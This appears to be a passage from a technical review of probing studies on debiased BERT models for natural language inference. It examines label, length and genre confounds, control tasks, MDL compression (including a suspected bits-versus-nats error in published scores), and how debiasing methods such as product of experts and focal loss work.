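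Suppose that 70% of overlapping pairs and 28% of other pairs are entailments. A probe that answers "overlap" whenever the label is entailment will be right about 70% of the positives and 72% of the negatives. Since the classes are equal, its accuracy is 71%. In general, if a is the share of entailments among the positives and b the share among the negatives, this probe scores

accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

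In real data the difference between a and b is probably larger. McCoy and colleagues found that 89% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs are entailments, compared with about a third of the rest, so predicting overlap from the label alone would be about 78% accurate. The shares Gururangan and colleagues found for SNLI give about 82%. Mendelson and Belinkov probed an ordinary fine-tuned BERT for Overlap and got 88.8% on MNLI and 93.8% on SNLI. The label could account for most, but not all, of the margin over chance in both cases.

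There is good evidence that the NLI label does not account for all of the probe's accuracy. The probe reached 77.4% on MNLI vectors from a BERT without fine-tuning, which had not been trained on any NLI labels. Accuracy rose to 88.8% with fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much of that rise comes from clearer information about overlap and how much from the label.

The calculation so far uses the correct labels, but the vector contains the model's prediction, and a biased model's prediction can indicate overlap better than the correct label does. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, labeled as entailment nearly all of SNLI's full-overlap entailment pairs and 87% of its full-overlap non-entailment pairs. A model that behaved like this in the invented example would label about 96% of overlapping pairs as entailment. If it still labeled 28% of the other pairs as entailment,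 a probe using only its prediction would score 84% instead of 71%.

Debiasing should weaken this shortcut, because a debiased model labels fewer overlapping pairs as entailment. The label confound alone would therefore tend to lower the probe's score on debiased models. Mendelson and Belinkov report that most scores rose instead, so the confound casts more doubt on their absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

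A reviewer suggested drawing each probing dataset from pairs with a single task label, so that knowing the correct label would not help the probe. Mendelson and Belinkov reply in a footnote that the trends were no different when they split the data by label. This is reassuring about how the models compare, but they give no figures, so we don't know how high the scores would be with the label held fixed.

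The test would also be weak for pairs that are not entailments. McCoy and colleagues found that these make up only 5% of MNLI's subsequence pairs. If that share holds in the test set, about four of its 77 positives are not entailments, which is too few to show a trend. For Overlap, about 25 positives would not be entailments.

### Length and genre

Short hypotheses are more likely to have full overlap. As a rough illustration, suppose each word of a hypothesis has an independent 60% chance of occurring in the premise. A three-word hypothesis would then have full overlap 22% of the time, and a ten-word hypothesis 0.6% of the time. For NegWords, longer hypotheses are more likely to contain a negation, because each extra word could be one.

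A probe can use hypothesis length as a shortcut, just as it can use the label. If 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives have hypotheses of at most seven words, a rule based on that cutoff is 65% accurate. The two shortcuts partly overlap, because annotators tended to write longer hypotheses for neutral pairs.

The encoders contain some information about sentence length. Mendelson and Belinkov tested their MNLI models on nine tasks from SentEval, an existing collection of probing tasks for single sentences. In one task, the probe sorts sentences into six length classes. Probes on debiased models averaged 50.8% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing.

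The debiased models also had a higher average compression for length than the ordinary fine-tuned model (2.24 against 1.49). If that difference is real, debiasing could raise a probe's score on Overlap just by making length easier to extract. The evidence is weak because the ordinary model's result varied a great deal (a standard deviation of 1.2). Still, the possibility is a reason to control for length when comparing models, which Mendelson and Belinkov do not report doing.

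Length may also help explain why probes did better than chance on a BERT with random weights (for instance, 59.7% on Overlap in MNLI). This BERT had the highest compression for length (3.0) of all the encoders tested.

Genre matters only for MNLI, because SNLI's premises are all photo captions. A probe might detect transcribed conversation from words like "yeah" and "uh". If people say "don't" more often in conversation than in government reports, detecting the genre would help predict NegWords. The effect is probably smaller than that of the label. For example, if conversation supplied 30% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, identifying the pairs that came from conversation would raise accuracy only to 55%.

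McCoy and colleagues conjecture that crowdsourcing generally produces few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, whatever the genre. They don't break their counts down by genre, though, and even if they are right, the frequency of overlap could still differ between genres.

### Negatives that are too easy

Random sampling causes another problem, which is most severe for Subsequence. Nearly all pairs that are not subsequences also lack full overlap. In MNLI's training set, only 6,555 of the 389,986 possible negatives (1.7%) have full overlap. A probe that detected full overlap perfectly but used no information about word order would correctly classify every positive and 98.3% of the negatives, for an accuracy of 99.2%.

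The Subsequence dataset therefore can't show whether an encoder represents an unbroken stretch of the premise or just a set of shared words. A high score on it is mostly further evidence about overlap. Drawing the negatives from pairs that have full overlap but are not subsequences would fix this. MNLI has more than enough of these pairs, with 6,555 for 2,716 positives in the training set and 155 for 77 in the test set.

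Overlap has a milder version of the same problem. Few randomly drawn hypotheses will be just one word short of full overlap, so a probe can do well with only a rough estimate of how many words the sentences share. This matters because Rajaee and colleagues found that the models' behavior changes sharply between nearly full and full overlap. A second test set, with negatives that each contain exactly one new word, would show whether the vector distinguishes the two.

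### Controlling for label, length and genre

The most direct remedy is to match the negatives to the positives. For each positive, the researcher draws a negative with the same task label, a hypothesis of about the same length and, in MNLI, the same genre. The task label then has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe that uses only the correct task label falls back to 50% accuracy. MNLI's training set has about 41 negatives for every Overlap positive, so there are plenty of candidates.

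With matching, however, if nearly nine in ten positives are entailments, nearly nine in ten negatives will be too, and the result will be weak evidence about other pairs. The alternative is to use equal numbers of all four combinations of overlap and entailment, but the rarest combination limits the size of the dataset. McCoy and colleagues found 261 non-entailed pairs, which allows 261 training pairs for each combination, or 1,044 in total.

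Matching on the correct label also leaves the model's wrong predictions as a clue. A researcher could match on the predicted label instead, but each model makes different predictions and would need its own dataset, so the models would no longer face the same test. It seems better to keep one dataset and report baselines next to the probe's score:

- a classifier that receives only the task label, once with the correct label and once with the model's prediction;
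- a classifier that receives only the lengths of the two sentences;
- a classifier that receives the label, lengths and genre together.

The combined baseline is the most informative because the three clues share information, so one can't simply add up their separate effects. If a probe scores 89% and the combined baseline 85%, the vectors may contain little about overlap beyond what the three clues give. MNLI also allows a separate test for genre, because it has one evaluation set with the training genres and another with different ones. A probe that relies on genre should do worse on the second.

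Minimal pairs offer tighter control. The researcher writes two hypotheses for one premise, with the same label and length, but only one has the property. The examples in this table are invented, and the premise entails both hypotheses in each row.

| Property | Premise | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A tall man bought a sofa. | A man bought a sofa. | A man bought a couch. |
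| Subsequence | The judge and the actor danced. | The actor danced. | The judge danced. |
| NegWords | The shop stayed shut all day. | The shop did not open. | The shop failed to open. |

The probe could still learn that "couch" means no overlap. Adding the premise "A tall man bought a couch" with the same two hypotheses prevents this, because the property values swap and neither word predicts them any more.

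McCoy and colleagues produced such pairs in bulk for HANS. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also ensured that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is a subsequence of its premise. Combining that part with the subsequence part gives a Subsequence probing dataset of 20,000 pairs. Every pair has full overlap, and half the pairs in each part are entailments.

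A probe trained on templates might learn to recognize the templates themselves. McCoy and colleagues saw something similar when they added HANS-like pairs to a model's training data but left out some of the templates. BERT did well on some of the missing kinds, but it got 0% on entailed passives, probably because its training data still contained many non-entailed ones. A probe trained on templates should therefore be tested on different ones. Template sentences also differ from most of MNLI, so the results are best read alongside those from natural pairs.

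### Small test sets

The test set for Subsequence on MNLI has only 154 pairs, so each one is worth 0.65 percentage points. At an accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.91 × 0.09 / 154 ) ≈ 0.023

for p = 0.91, or about 2.3 points. A 95% interval around 91% therefore runs from roughly 86% to 96%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points for Overlap on MNLI and 0.5 points for NegWords on MNLI.

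This is large compared with the differences between models. In Mendelson and Belinkov's results for Subsequence on MNLI, the probe averages 91.3% on the ordinary fine-tuned model and between 92.5% and 95.1% on the debiased ones, a difference of two to six test pairs. Mendelson and Belinkov trained each model with five random seeds and report the standard deviation, which measures how much the models vary but not how much the result depends on which 154 pairs are in the test set.

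The separate standard errors overstate the uncertainty in comparing two models on the same pairs, because some pairs will be hard for both. The researcher should count the pairs that only one probe gets right and test whether those favor one model. A larger test set would also help. Holding out a tenth of MNLI's training data before fine-tuning would yield about 540 balanced Subsequence pairs and reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. Sample size is less of a problem for compression, because it uses all 5,432 training pairs.

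### Evidence from other probing datasets

The confounds in bias probes are partly hypothetical, since nobody seems to have published the label-only and length-only baselines. But similar flaws have distorted results in edge probing, where a probe predicts a grammatical or semantic property of a word or phrase, or a relation between two of them. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge probing datasets. In many of them, most test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same answer, so a probe can get those items right by memorizing them. In one part-of-speech dataset, 98% of test items were repeated in this way.

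When they removed the repeated items, a linear probe's accuracy on that part-of-speech dataset fell from about 97% to 82% for ordinary BERT, and from about 62% to 17% for a BERT with random weights. The random encoder lost more accuracy than ordinary BERT on 11 of the 17 datasets. So the repeated items had made an untrained network look much better than it was, and had hidden much of the difference between the encoders.

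Class balance also affected probe accuracy. In a dataset on whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the answer was "no" for 78% of the test items, and a linear probe's accuracy rose after the filtering. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra rebalanced the data, accuracy fell as expected, and it fell more for the random encoders.

Exact repetition is probably rare among sentence pairs, but single words could have a similar effect. Annotators of SNLI often wrote "outdoors" in entailed hypotheses, and photo captions seldom use the word. A probe could learn that a hypothesis with "outdoors" almost never has full overlap, without comparing it to the premise. To check for this, a researcher can train a simple classifier to predict Overlap from the words of the hypothesis alone. Overlap depends on both sentences, so any score above 50% means the dataset has a flaw. The pairs that this classifier gets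 wrong would make a useful harder test set, although some cues may well predict the wrong label in those pairs.

The size of the dataset and the choice of classifier can also change the results. Eger and colleagues scored seven sentence encoders on nine English probing tasks, using four types of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000. They then measured how well the encoders' scores correlated across these settings. With logistic regression, a linear classifier, the correlation between scores at two training sizes averaged 0.81 but was as low as 0.50. The correlation between logistic regression and a small neural network averaged 0.79, but with naive Bayes, another simple classifier, it averaged only 0.20.

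Results were most stable with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples and least stable with 2,000 or 100,000. The most stable combination was logistic regression with 10,000 examples. Eger and colleagues warn that stability means only that most settings agree, not that the results are correct. Their correlations are based on only seven encoders, which encoded single sentences rather than pairs.

With those reservations, the linear probe that Mendelson and Belinkov use looks like a reasonable choice, and their datasets for Overlap on MNLI and NegWords on FEVER are close to the most stable sizes. The two Subsequence datasets are well below those sizes, and NegWords on MNLI, with 126,232 pairs, is far above them. The number of pairs for a given property and source is the same for every model, so size is less of a problem when comparing models than when comparing properties. A probe for NegWords on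 MNLI has 23 times as many examples to learn from as one for Subsequence. Cutting every training set to the size of the smallest, 4,438 pairs, would remove that difference, and repeating this with several random samples would show how much the scores depend on which pairs are kept.

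## How is the amount of bias in a representation measured?

Mendelson and Belinkov report accuracy and compression for most of their probes. Compression is their measure of extractability and the basis for their main conclusions.

### The linear probe

For a property with two values, the linear probe amounts to one weighted sum of the entries of BERT's pooled vector h,

z = w · h + b,

which the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability that the pair has the property. The probe has 769 numbers to learn: the 768 weights in w and the constant b.

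A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates most of the pairs that have the property from most of those that don't. It will miss a property that the encoder stores nonlinearly. But BERT's own classification layer is also linear, so the probe detects roughly what that layer could use.

However, high accuracy can reflect what the probe learned more than what the encoder computed. If a vector preserves everything about the input text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any property of the text from it.

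### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this problem. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word's vector in ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. They also set a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and the probe had to predict that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing one tag per word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

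| Probe | Vectors | Accuracy on real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the latter also got 92.8% of the random tags right, against 71.2% for the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped, but dropout, the most popular way of regularizing a probe, mostly did not. These results favor the linear probe that Mendelson and Belinkov use, although even a linear probe can evidently memorize a lot.

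Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. ELMo's first layer gives slightly better tagging accuracy than its second, but the second layer is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word the vector stands for, and knowing the word helps a lot in tagging.

Their control task does not carry over directly to sentence pairs. It works because words recur, so a probe that has memorized the tag for "dog" can use it again in the test set. Sentence pairs hardly ever recur. If a researcher labeled each pair by coin flip, every probe would score about 50% on the test pairs, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as random labels for inputs. That description omits the need for inputs to recur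 in the test set, without which the control is uninformative for sentence pairs.

A control for sentence pairs needs some other structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a useful example. Its probes predict whether patching in a language model's internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead to success. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between labels and position but removes any other link between labels and states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

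For Overlap, the equivalent control would shuffle the property's values among pairs with the same task label and a similar hypothesis length. The control probe could then beat 50% only by recovering label and length from the vector, and the accuracy gap between the two probes would measure what the vector contains about overlap beyond label and length. This has an advantage over a baseline that receives the label and length directly, because both probes have to extract their information from the same vector.

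NegWords needs a different control. The researcher could replace the list of negative words with 27 random words of similar frequency that don't predict the task label. If a probe detects those words just as well, a high NegWords score may only mean that the encoder preserves words in general. Mendelson and Belinkov report no control task of either kind.

Control tasks are a disputed measure of a probe's quality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags do not resemble natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model for that task simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the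 comparison, but another experiment in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that assigning labels at random does not guarantee that the representation contains no information about them. The same doubt applies to the 27 random words, since an encoder may well record them.

### Measuring the cost of a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a control task. They treat the probe as a way to send a message. Alice has the vectors x₁, …, xₙ and the property values y₁, …, yₙ. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the values in as few bits as possible.

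If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives each value a probability, an efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on a value with probability p. A value with probability 0.5 costs one bit. One with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, but if the probe gives 0.9 to the wrong value, the right one has probability 0.1 and costs 3.3 bits. The whole message costs

L_p = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already minimize when they train a probe. Without a probe, Alice can use a *uniform code*, which treats all K possible values as equally likely and costs n log₂ K bits. For a binary property, that is one bit per pair.

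But Bob does not start with a trained probe. If Alice could train one on all the values and share it for free, she could use a probe that had memorized the answers, and the message would cost almost nothing. The total has to include the cost of conveying the probe itself. One option, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights explicitly. The *online code* never sends the weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a series of cutoffs t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
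2. Alice sends the first t₁ values with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on those values. They start from the same seed, so their probes are identical.
4. Alice encodes the next block with this probe, and Bob uses his copy to decode it.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat steps 4 and 5 until Bob has all the values.

The first block costs t₁ log₂ K bits. Each later block costs its cross-entropy under a probe that has seen only the earlier blocks. Adding these up gives

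L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ pᵢ(y_(tᵢ+1), …, y_(tᵢ₊₁) | x_(tᵢ+1), …, x_(tᵢ₊₁)),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ pairs. Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by this total:

C = n log₂ K / L_online.

Suppose Alice has 100 binary values to send, in four blocks:

| Block | Values | Bits per value | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
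| 3 | 30 | 0.6 | 18 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 52 |

The uniform code would need 100 bits, so compression is 100/52, or 1.92. If another encoder's probes learn more slowly, and the blocks take 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.3 bits per value, the total is 62 bits and compression falls to 1.61. The last probe is equally good in both cases, so testing only that probe might not show the difference.

Voita and Titov found that code length could separate tasks that accuracy ranked in the wrong order. They repeated the tagging experiment with a larger probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, the probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. But the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe could learn both tasks, but it needed more data to memorize random tags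 than to learn grammatical regularities. Unlike accuracy, code length was also stable across ten probe settings. The variational code gave similar results, but the online code is easier to add to an existing experiment because it uses an ordinary probe.

### The eleven training fractions

Mendelson and Belinkov use the online code with cutoffs at 2, 3, 4.4, 6.5, 9.5, 14, 21, 31, 45.7, 67.6 and 100% of the training pairs. They train one probe on the pairs up to each cutoff. Each of the first ten probes encodes the block of pairs between its cutoff and the next. They measure accuracy on the test set with the eleventh probe, which is trained on all the pairs.

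Voita and Titov train their first probe on 0.1% of the training data, which suits their 950,028 training words. Subsequence on MNLI has only 5,432 training pairs, so 0.1% would be five pairs, and a probe trained on so few could be extremely overconfident. Starting at 2% gives the first probe about 109 pairs.

The choice of cutoffs affects the score. The first 2% of the values always take one bit each to encode, so compression could not exceed 50 even if a probe learned the property perfectly after the first block. With a first block of 0.1%, the limit would be 1,000. Compression scores from studies with different cutoffs are therefore not directly comparable.

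Compression can also fall below 1, although Mendelson and Belinkov state 1 as the lower limit. Encoding with a probe that always answers "50%" takes one bit per value, which gives a compression of exactly 1. If the probe is confidently wrong, encoding takes more bits than the uniform code and compression can drop below 1, most likely in the early blocks.

### Three reference encoders

A compression of 3.2 means little on its own, so for comparison Mendelson and Belinkov also probe three encoders with the same architecture as the debiased ones.

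The first is a BERT with random weights, whose vectors can still reveal crude features such as length. Its score estimates how much of the property a probe can pick up from those features alone. A random encoder can be hard to beat on accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer, and the two differed clearly only in selectivity.

The second baseline is pre-trained BERT before any fine-tuning. The difference between its score and the random encoder's comes from pre-training. However, the probe reads only the pooled vector, which summarizes the pair poorly before fine-tuning. Even if the probe scores low, the vectors of the individual words may still encode the property, and later training could use it.

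The third is a BERT fine-tuned in the ordinary way on SNLI, MNLI or FEVER, which is the proper baseline for a debiased model. Comparing a debiased model with the pre-trained one would mix the effect of debiasing with the often larger effect of learning the task. For Overlap on MNLI, compression is 1.4 for the random encoder, 1.9 for the pre-trained one and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### An oddly high floor

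Mendelson and Belinkov report a compression of about 1.4 for the random encoders, which is suspiciously high for a probe with about 60% accuracy. Such a probe has learned very little, so its compression should be close to 1. If it gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 every time and was right 60% of the time, encoding each value would take 0.97 bits and compression would be 1.03.

A probe can do better than 1.03 at the same accuracy if it is sure about some pairs and unsure about others. The best case for a well-calibrated probe, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, is to be certain about some pairs and to guess on the rest. Half of its guesses are wrong, so at an accuracy of a it guesses on a share 2(1 − a) of the pairs, and each guess costs one bit. Its compression is then at most

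1 / (2(1 − a)).

The table compares this limit with the scores Mendelson and Belinkov report for random encoders. The last column shows each reported compression divided by 1.44.

| Property and source | Accuracy (%) | Limit on compression | Reported compression | Reported ÷ 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MNLI | 59.7 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 61.1 | 1.29 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 64.9 | 1.42 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
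| Subsequence, SNLI | 55.8 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| NegWords, MNLI | 56.8 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| NegWords, SNLI | 59.8 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| NegWords, FEVER | 56.9 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 0.95 |

Six of the seven reported scores are above the limit, and the seventh is just below it. The limit is generous because it ignores the early probes, which had less data and should have done worse.

The most likely explanation is that the units were mixed. Machine-learning libraries usually compute cross-entropy with natural logarithms, which gives the code length in *nats*. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. If a program computes the uniform code in bits and the online code in nats, a useless probe appears to need only 0.693 bits per value, and its compression comes out as 1/0.693 = 1.44. Mendelson and Belinkov write "log" in their formula for the uniform code without giving the base.

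Dividing by 1.44 brings all seven scores to between 0.95 and 1.03, about where they should be. The same pattern appears in their SentEval tests. The random encoder's compression is between 1.37 and 1.48 on six binary tasks, such as identifying the tense of the main verb or detecting whether two adjacent words have been swapped. It would be strange for an untrained network to contain the same modest amount of information about so many unrelated properties.

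This is an inference from the published numbers. It could be confirmed by checking whether the code that technion-cs-nlp hosts on GitHub converts the loss to bits. Running the program with random noise in place of the vectors would also test it. A correct program should report a compression of about 1 or slightly less, while one that mixes units should report about 1.4.

One compression score is still too high for its accuracy after the correction. For NegWords on MNLI, the pre-trained encoder has a compression of 1.57 but an accuracy of only 52.8%. Dividing the compression by 1.44 gives 1.09, slightly above the limit of 1.06 for that accuracy. The accuracy may be the misleading number, since the same encoder gets 76.1% on SNLI and 71.0% on FEVER. A probe with a slightly misplaced boundary can get many answers wrong even though its probabilities carry some information.

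If the explanation is right, correcting the scores means dividing them all by the same number, which changes neither the ranking of the encoders nor the correlations that Mendelson and Belinkov calculate between compression and performance on challenge sets. The program may instead have computed the first block in bits and only the later blocks in nats. The correction would then vary slightly with the score, but a higher reported compression would still mean a shorter code.

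The absolute scores would fall. The ordinary fine-tuned model's score for Overlap on MNLI would drop from 3.2 to 2.2, and the highest score in the paper would drop from 6.7 to about 4.6. Differences between models would shrink in the same proportion. A researcher who computes compression correctly and compares it with the published scores would wrongly conclude that the new encoder contains much less bias.

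### Is compression better than accuracy?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who found repeated items in edge probing datasets, also question whether MDL probes are "inherently better" than simple classifiers. The MDL principle was designed for choosing between classes of models for one dataset. It prefers the class with the shortest total description, which consists of a cost for poor fit and a cost for complexity. For a simple model with p parameters and a large number n of examples, the complexity cost is approximately

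(p/2) log n.

Probing reverses this setup by using one class of probe on two datasets, the vectors from encoder A and the vectors from encoder B. Both datasets have the same n and the probes have the same p, so the complexity penalty cancels out when the encoders are compared. The encoders then differ only in fit, which an ordinary classifier already measures.

The argument depends on having plenty of data, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they do not intend it as a general criticism of MDL probes. The argument works reasonably well for NegWords on MNLI, where n is 126,232. With 769 parameters, the formula gives a complexity cost of about 6,500 bits, or 5% of the uniform code. For Subsequence on MNLI, it gives about 4,800 bits, or 88% of the uniform code. That is far more than the whole online code that Mendelson and Belinkov's scores imply. The approximation clearly fails with so few examples,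 so the cost of learning could still differ between encoders.

However, the best evidence for MDL comes from a much larger probe. Voita and Titov's probe had a million weights between its two hidden layers alone, more than the number of words it was trained on, so it had ample room to memorize. A linear probe with 769 parameters has far less room, so compression may add little.

Compression can also make differences look bigger than they do in accuracy because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On SNLI's NegWords task, one debiased model raises accuracy from 92.9% to 95.4% and compression from 3.48 to 5.24. The error rate falls by 35% and the code length by 34%, so the error rate alone would have shown a similar change here.

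Researchers have also used compression to measure social bias. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that extractability was a better indicator of debiasing than an adapted version of WEAT, an older test that compares associations between word vectors. This result supports probing, but it does not show whether compression is a better measure than the accuracy of the same probe.

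Voita and Titov describe a calculation that would help show whether compression measures something about dataset bias that held-out cross-entropy misses. They estimate the code length of the probe itself by taking the online code length and subtracting the total cross-entropy, on the training data, of a probe trained on all of that data. Mendelson and Belinkov already train this probe, so the extra work would be small. If the probe's code length were about the same for every encoder, held-out cross-entropy should rank the encoders in nearly the same order as compression. If it were clearly shorter for some encoders, compression would be capturing a difference in how quickly a probe can learn the bias.

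## What do the probes find in ordinary and debiased models?

Mendelson and Belinkov found that fine-tuning BERT on an inference dataset makes overlap and negation much easier to read from its vectors, and that most debiasing methods make them easier still. They describe this main result as surprising because the debiasing methods also improve the models' answers on challenge sets.

### How the debiasing methods work

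The debiasing methods tested all use a *bias-only model*, a deliberately weak or restricted classifier that captures the bias. During training, this model identifies the pairs that can be classified correctly from the bias alone, and the main model learns less from them. After training, the main model makes predictions alone.

Let p_b and p_m be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to a pair's correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the average of −log p_m over the N training pairs. *Example reweighting* multiplies each pair's loss by 1 − p_b. *Debiased focal loss* (DFL) raises that weight to a power γ, the *focusing parameter*:

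L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − p_b,i)^γ log p_m,i.

With γ = 1, the two methods have the same loss. The weighting can strongly favor counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for pairs that fit the rule and 0.1 for pairs that contradict it, the two groups have nearly equal total weights with γ = 1 (216 and 235). With γ = 2, the 261 counterexamples outweigh the other pairs by about 10 to 1.

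*Product of experts* (PoE) leaves the weights alone and combines the two models' predictions. For each label y, it multiplies their probabilities and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

q(y) = p_b(y) · p_m(y) / Σ_y′ p_b(y′) · p_m(y′).

Mendelson and Belinkov write this combination as a softmax over log p_b + log p_m. Training minimizes −log q for the correct label. Suppose the main model gives entailment 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each, while the bias-only model gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined probability of entailment is 0.84. If entailment is correct, the gradient on the main model's score for it is 0.16, compared with 0.6 if the main model were trained alone, so the main model learns little from the pair. If neutral is correct, the gradient on its score grows from 0.7 to 0.92.

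*Confidence regularization* (ConfReg) changes the training targets. It first trains a teacher model in the ordinary way, then trains a new model of the same size to imitate the teacher's probabilities after flattening them wherever the bias-only model is confident. In the version that Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych proposed in 2020, the target for label y is

s(y) = p_t(y)^(1 − p_b) / Σ_y′ p_t(y′)^(1 − p_b),

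where p_t(y) is the teacher's probability for y and p_b is again the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. If the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and p_b is 0.9, the targets become 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. If p_b is only 0.1, they stay close to the teacher's, at 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04. The new model therefore trains on every pair at full weight but learns to be unsure about the ones that the bias would solve.

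### Three kinds of bias-only model

An explicit bias-only model receives only the biased features. For NegWords, Mendelson and Belinkov used a model that sees only the hypothesis or claim. For the lexical biases, their model received five kinds of input: whether the premise contains every hypothesis word, whether the hypothesis is a contiguous subsequence of the premise, whether it is a subtree of the premise's parse, how many tokens the sentences share relative to the premise's length, and how similar their BERT token vectors are. The first two inputs are the Overlap and Subsequence properties themselves, so the probes for these properties test for features that the researchers explicitly tried to stop the debiased model from relying on.

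An implicit bias-only model takes the whole sentence pair as input but is too weak to learn much beyond the shortcuts. It can be either TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters compared with BERT-base's 110 million, or a full-sized BERT trained on only a few examples (2,000 for MNLI, 3,000 for SNLI and 500 for FEVER). The BERT trained on 3,000 SNLI examples was confident on those examples and still classified more than 60% of the whole training set correctly.

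Researchers either train the bias-only model first and freeze it (a *pipeline*) or train it together with the main model (*end-to-end* training). ConfReg needs a fully trained teacher model, so it works only in a pipeline. Some other combinations failed to converge, which left six to eight debiased models per task.

### Overlap and Subsequence on MNLI

Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented every method in one codebase, with BERT-base as the main model. The table gives each model's average compression and its percent accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in the part of HANS that matches the property. The compression scores here and below are as published, uncorrected for the suspected mix-up of units.

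| Bias-only model | Method | Overlap compression | HANS, overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Explicit features | DFL, end-to-end | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Explicit features | PoE, end-to-end | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Few examples | ConfReg | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
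| Few examples | DFL | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| TinyBERT | DFL | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| TinyBERT | DFL, end-to-end | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| TinyBERT | PoE | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| TinyBERT | PoE, end-to-end | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

All eight debiased models have higher compression than the ordinary one on both properties. Even the smallest rise, from 3.2 to 3.6 for PoE with TinyBERT, is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. Probe accuracy on Overlap also rises, from 88.8% to between 90.9% and 93.6%.

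The gains on HANS are less certain for some of the models. The ordinary model's score of 38.9% has a standard deviation of 18.8 points across its five seeds, so the improvement to 53.2% with ConfReg could be due to chance. On the subsequence pairs, the ordinary model is almost always wrong and every debiased model does better, but only one gets more than half of them right.

### The other datasets and NegWords

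The challenge sets for NegWords are the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI, and FEVER-Symmetric.

| Property and dataset | Compression, pre-trained | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Challenge accuracy, ordinary | Challenge accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.8 | 48.4 | 55.7 to 70.8 |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 to 6.7 | 2.4 | 6.9 to 21.0 |
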